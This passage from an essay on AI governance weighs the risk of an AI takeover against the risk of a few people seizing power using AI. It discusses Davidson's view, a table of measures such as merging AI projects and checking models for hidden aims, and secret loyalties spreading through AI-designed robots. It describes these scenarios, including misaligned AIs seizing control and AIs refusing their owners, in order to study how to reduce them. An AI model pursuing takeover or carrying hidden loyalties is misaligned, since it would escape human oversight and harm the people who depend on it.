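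The relevant comparison is between the kinds of AI and person that would seize power, not the average AI and the average person. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control. It might also show that they had failed to give it good values, but Davidson thinks one failure could happen without the other. People who seize power are more likely than most to be narcissistic or psychopathic, and some might want revenge or enjoy hurting others. Davidson thinks an AI would be less likely to have these motives.

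His argument relies heavily on future AIs resembling the friendly chatbots of early 2025. He acknowledges that developers may train later systems mostly on automated tasks, which reward finishing the job and using resources well. An AI with those drives might fill the galaxy with efficient factories of no value to anyone. Human rulers, however bad, would probably want friendship and pleasure, at least for themselves. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

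This disagreement affects the case for a merger. In the example above, the merger was worthwhile if the risk of an AI takeover would otherwise be above 25%. That threshold would rise to 50% if human rule were twice as bad as AI rule, and fall to 12.5% if it were half as bad.

### Does the number of powers matter more here?

Whether power is divided seems to matter more when people hold it than when misaligned AIs do. If all the AIs are misaligned, humans might gain nothing from their rivalry. But if several democracies each have obedient AI, their rivalry helps prevent one leader from ruling everyone, and their citizens already have some power. Even selfish human rulers need food and breathable air, so they have a reason to keep the planet habitable. A flaw in a standard training method could also make every AI misaligned at once, without making every politician want to rule the world.

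These advantages are limited. Rival dictators can cooperate against their subjects, just as rival empires cooperated against the people they colonised. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI might let states make permanently binding commitments, which a regime could use to extort permanent recognition from others. And apparent rivals may not be independent. Forethought warns that an army gains little protection from buying robots from several manufacturers if those manufacturers all use the same developer's AI to design them, because a secret loyalty in that AI could spread to all the robots.

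Some measures that make an AI takeover less likely would make it easier for people to seize power, while others would reduce both risks.

| Measure | Risk of an AI takeover | Risk that a few people seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the AI projects | Lower if there is less racing, higher if China races harder | Higher |
| Make AIs reliably obey their owners | Lower | Higher |
| Train AIs to obey the law even when their owners don't | Lower if the training works | Lower |
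| Check models for hidden aims | Lower | Lower |
| Give the government more control over AI companies | Lower if it enforces safety rules | Lower for executives, higher for officials |

The clearest conflict is over whether AI should always obey its owner. 80,000 Hours observes that ambitious people may be less willing to use AI to seize power if they fear it will turn on them. Preventing AI from turning on honest users would also prevent it from turning on aspiring dictators, unless it refused to help with a coup. But an AI that could refuse its owner would need to judge which orders were legal, perhaps during a constitutional crisis in which the courts and the president disagreed.

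Requiring several people to approve dangerous orders would avoid some of this difficulty. If each of three officers has an independent 10% chance of supporting a coup, the chance that all three do is 0.1%. This would protect much less if the president could choose the officers, and requiring too many approvals might delay a legitimate defence.

Decisions about access raise the same trade-off between concentrating power and spreading dangerous tools. OpenAI restricts access to Astra's most advanced hacking functions, which makes it harder for criminals to use them but also means fewer people have them. Forethought recommends giving such capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems and having several independent groups monitor their use. This would deny any one group exclusive access without making the tools available to everyone.
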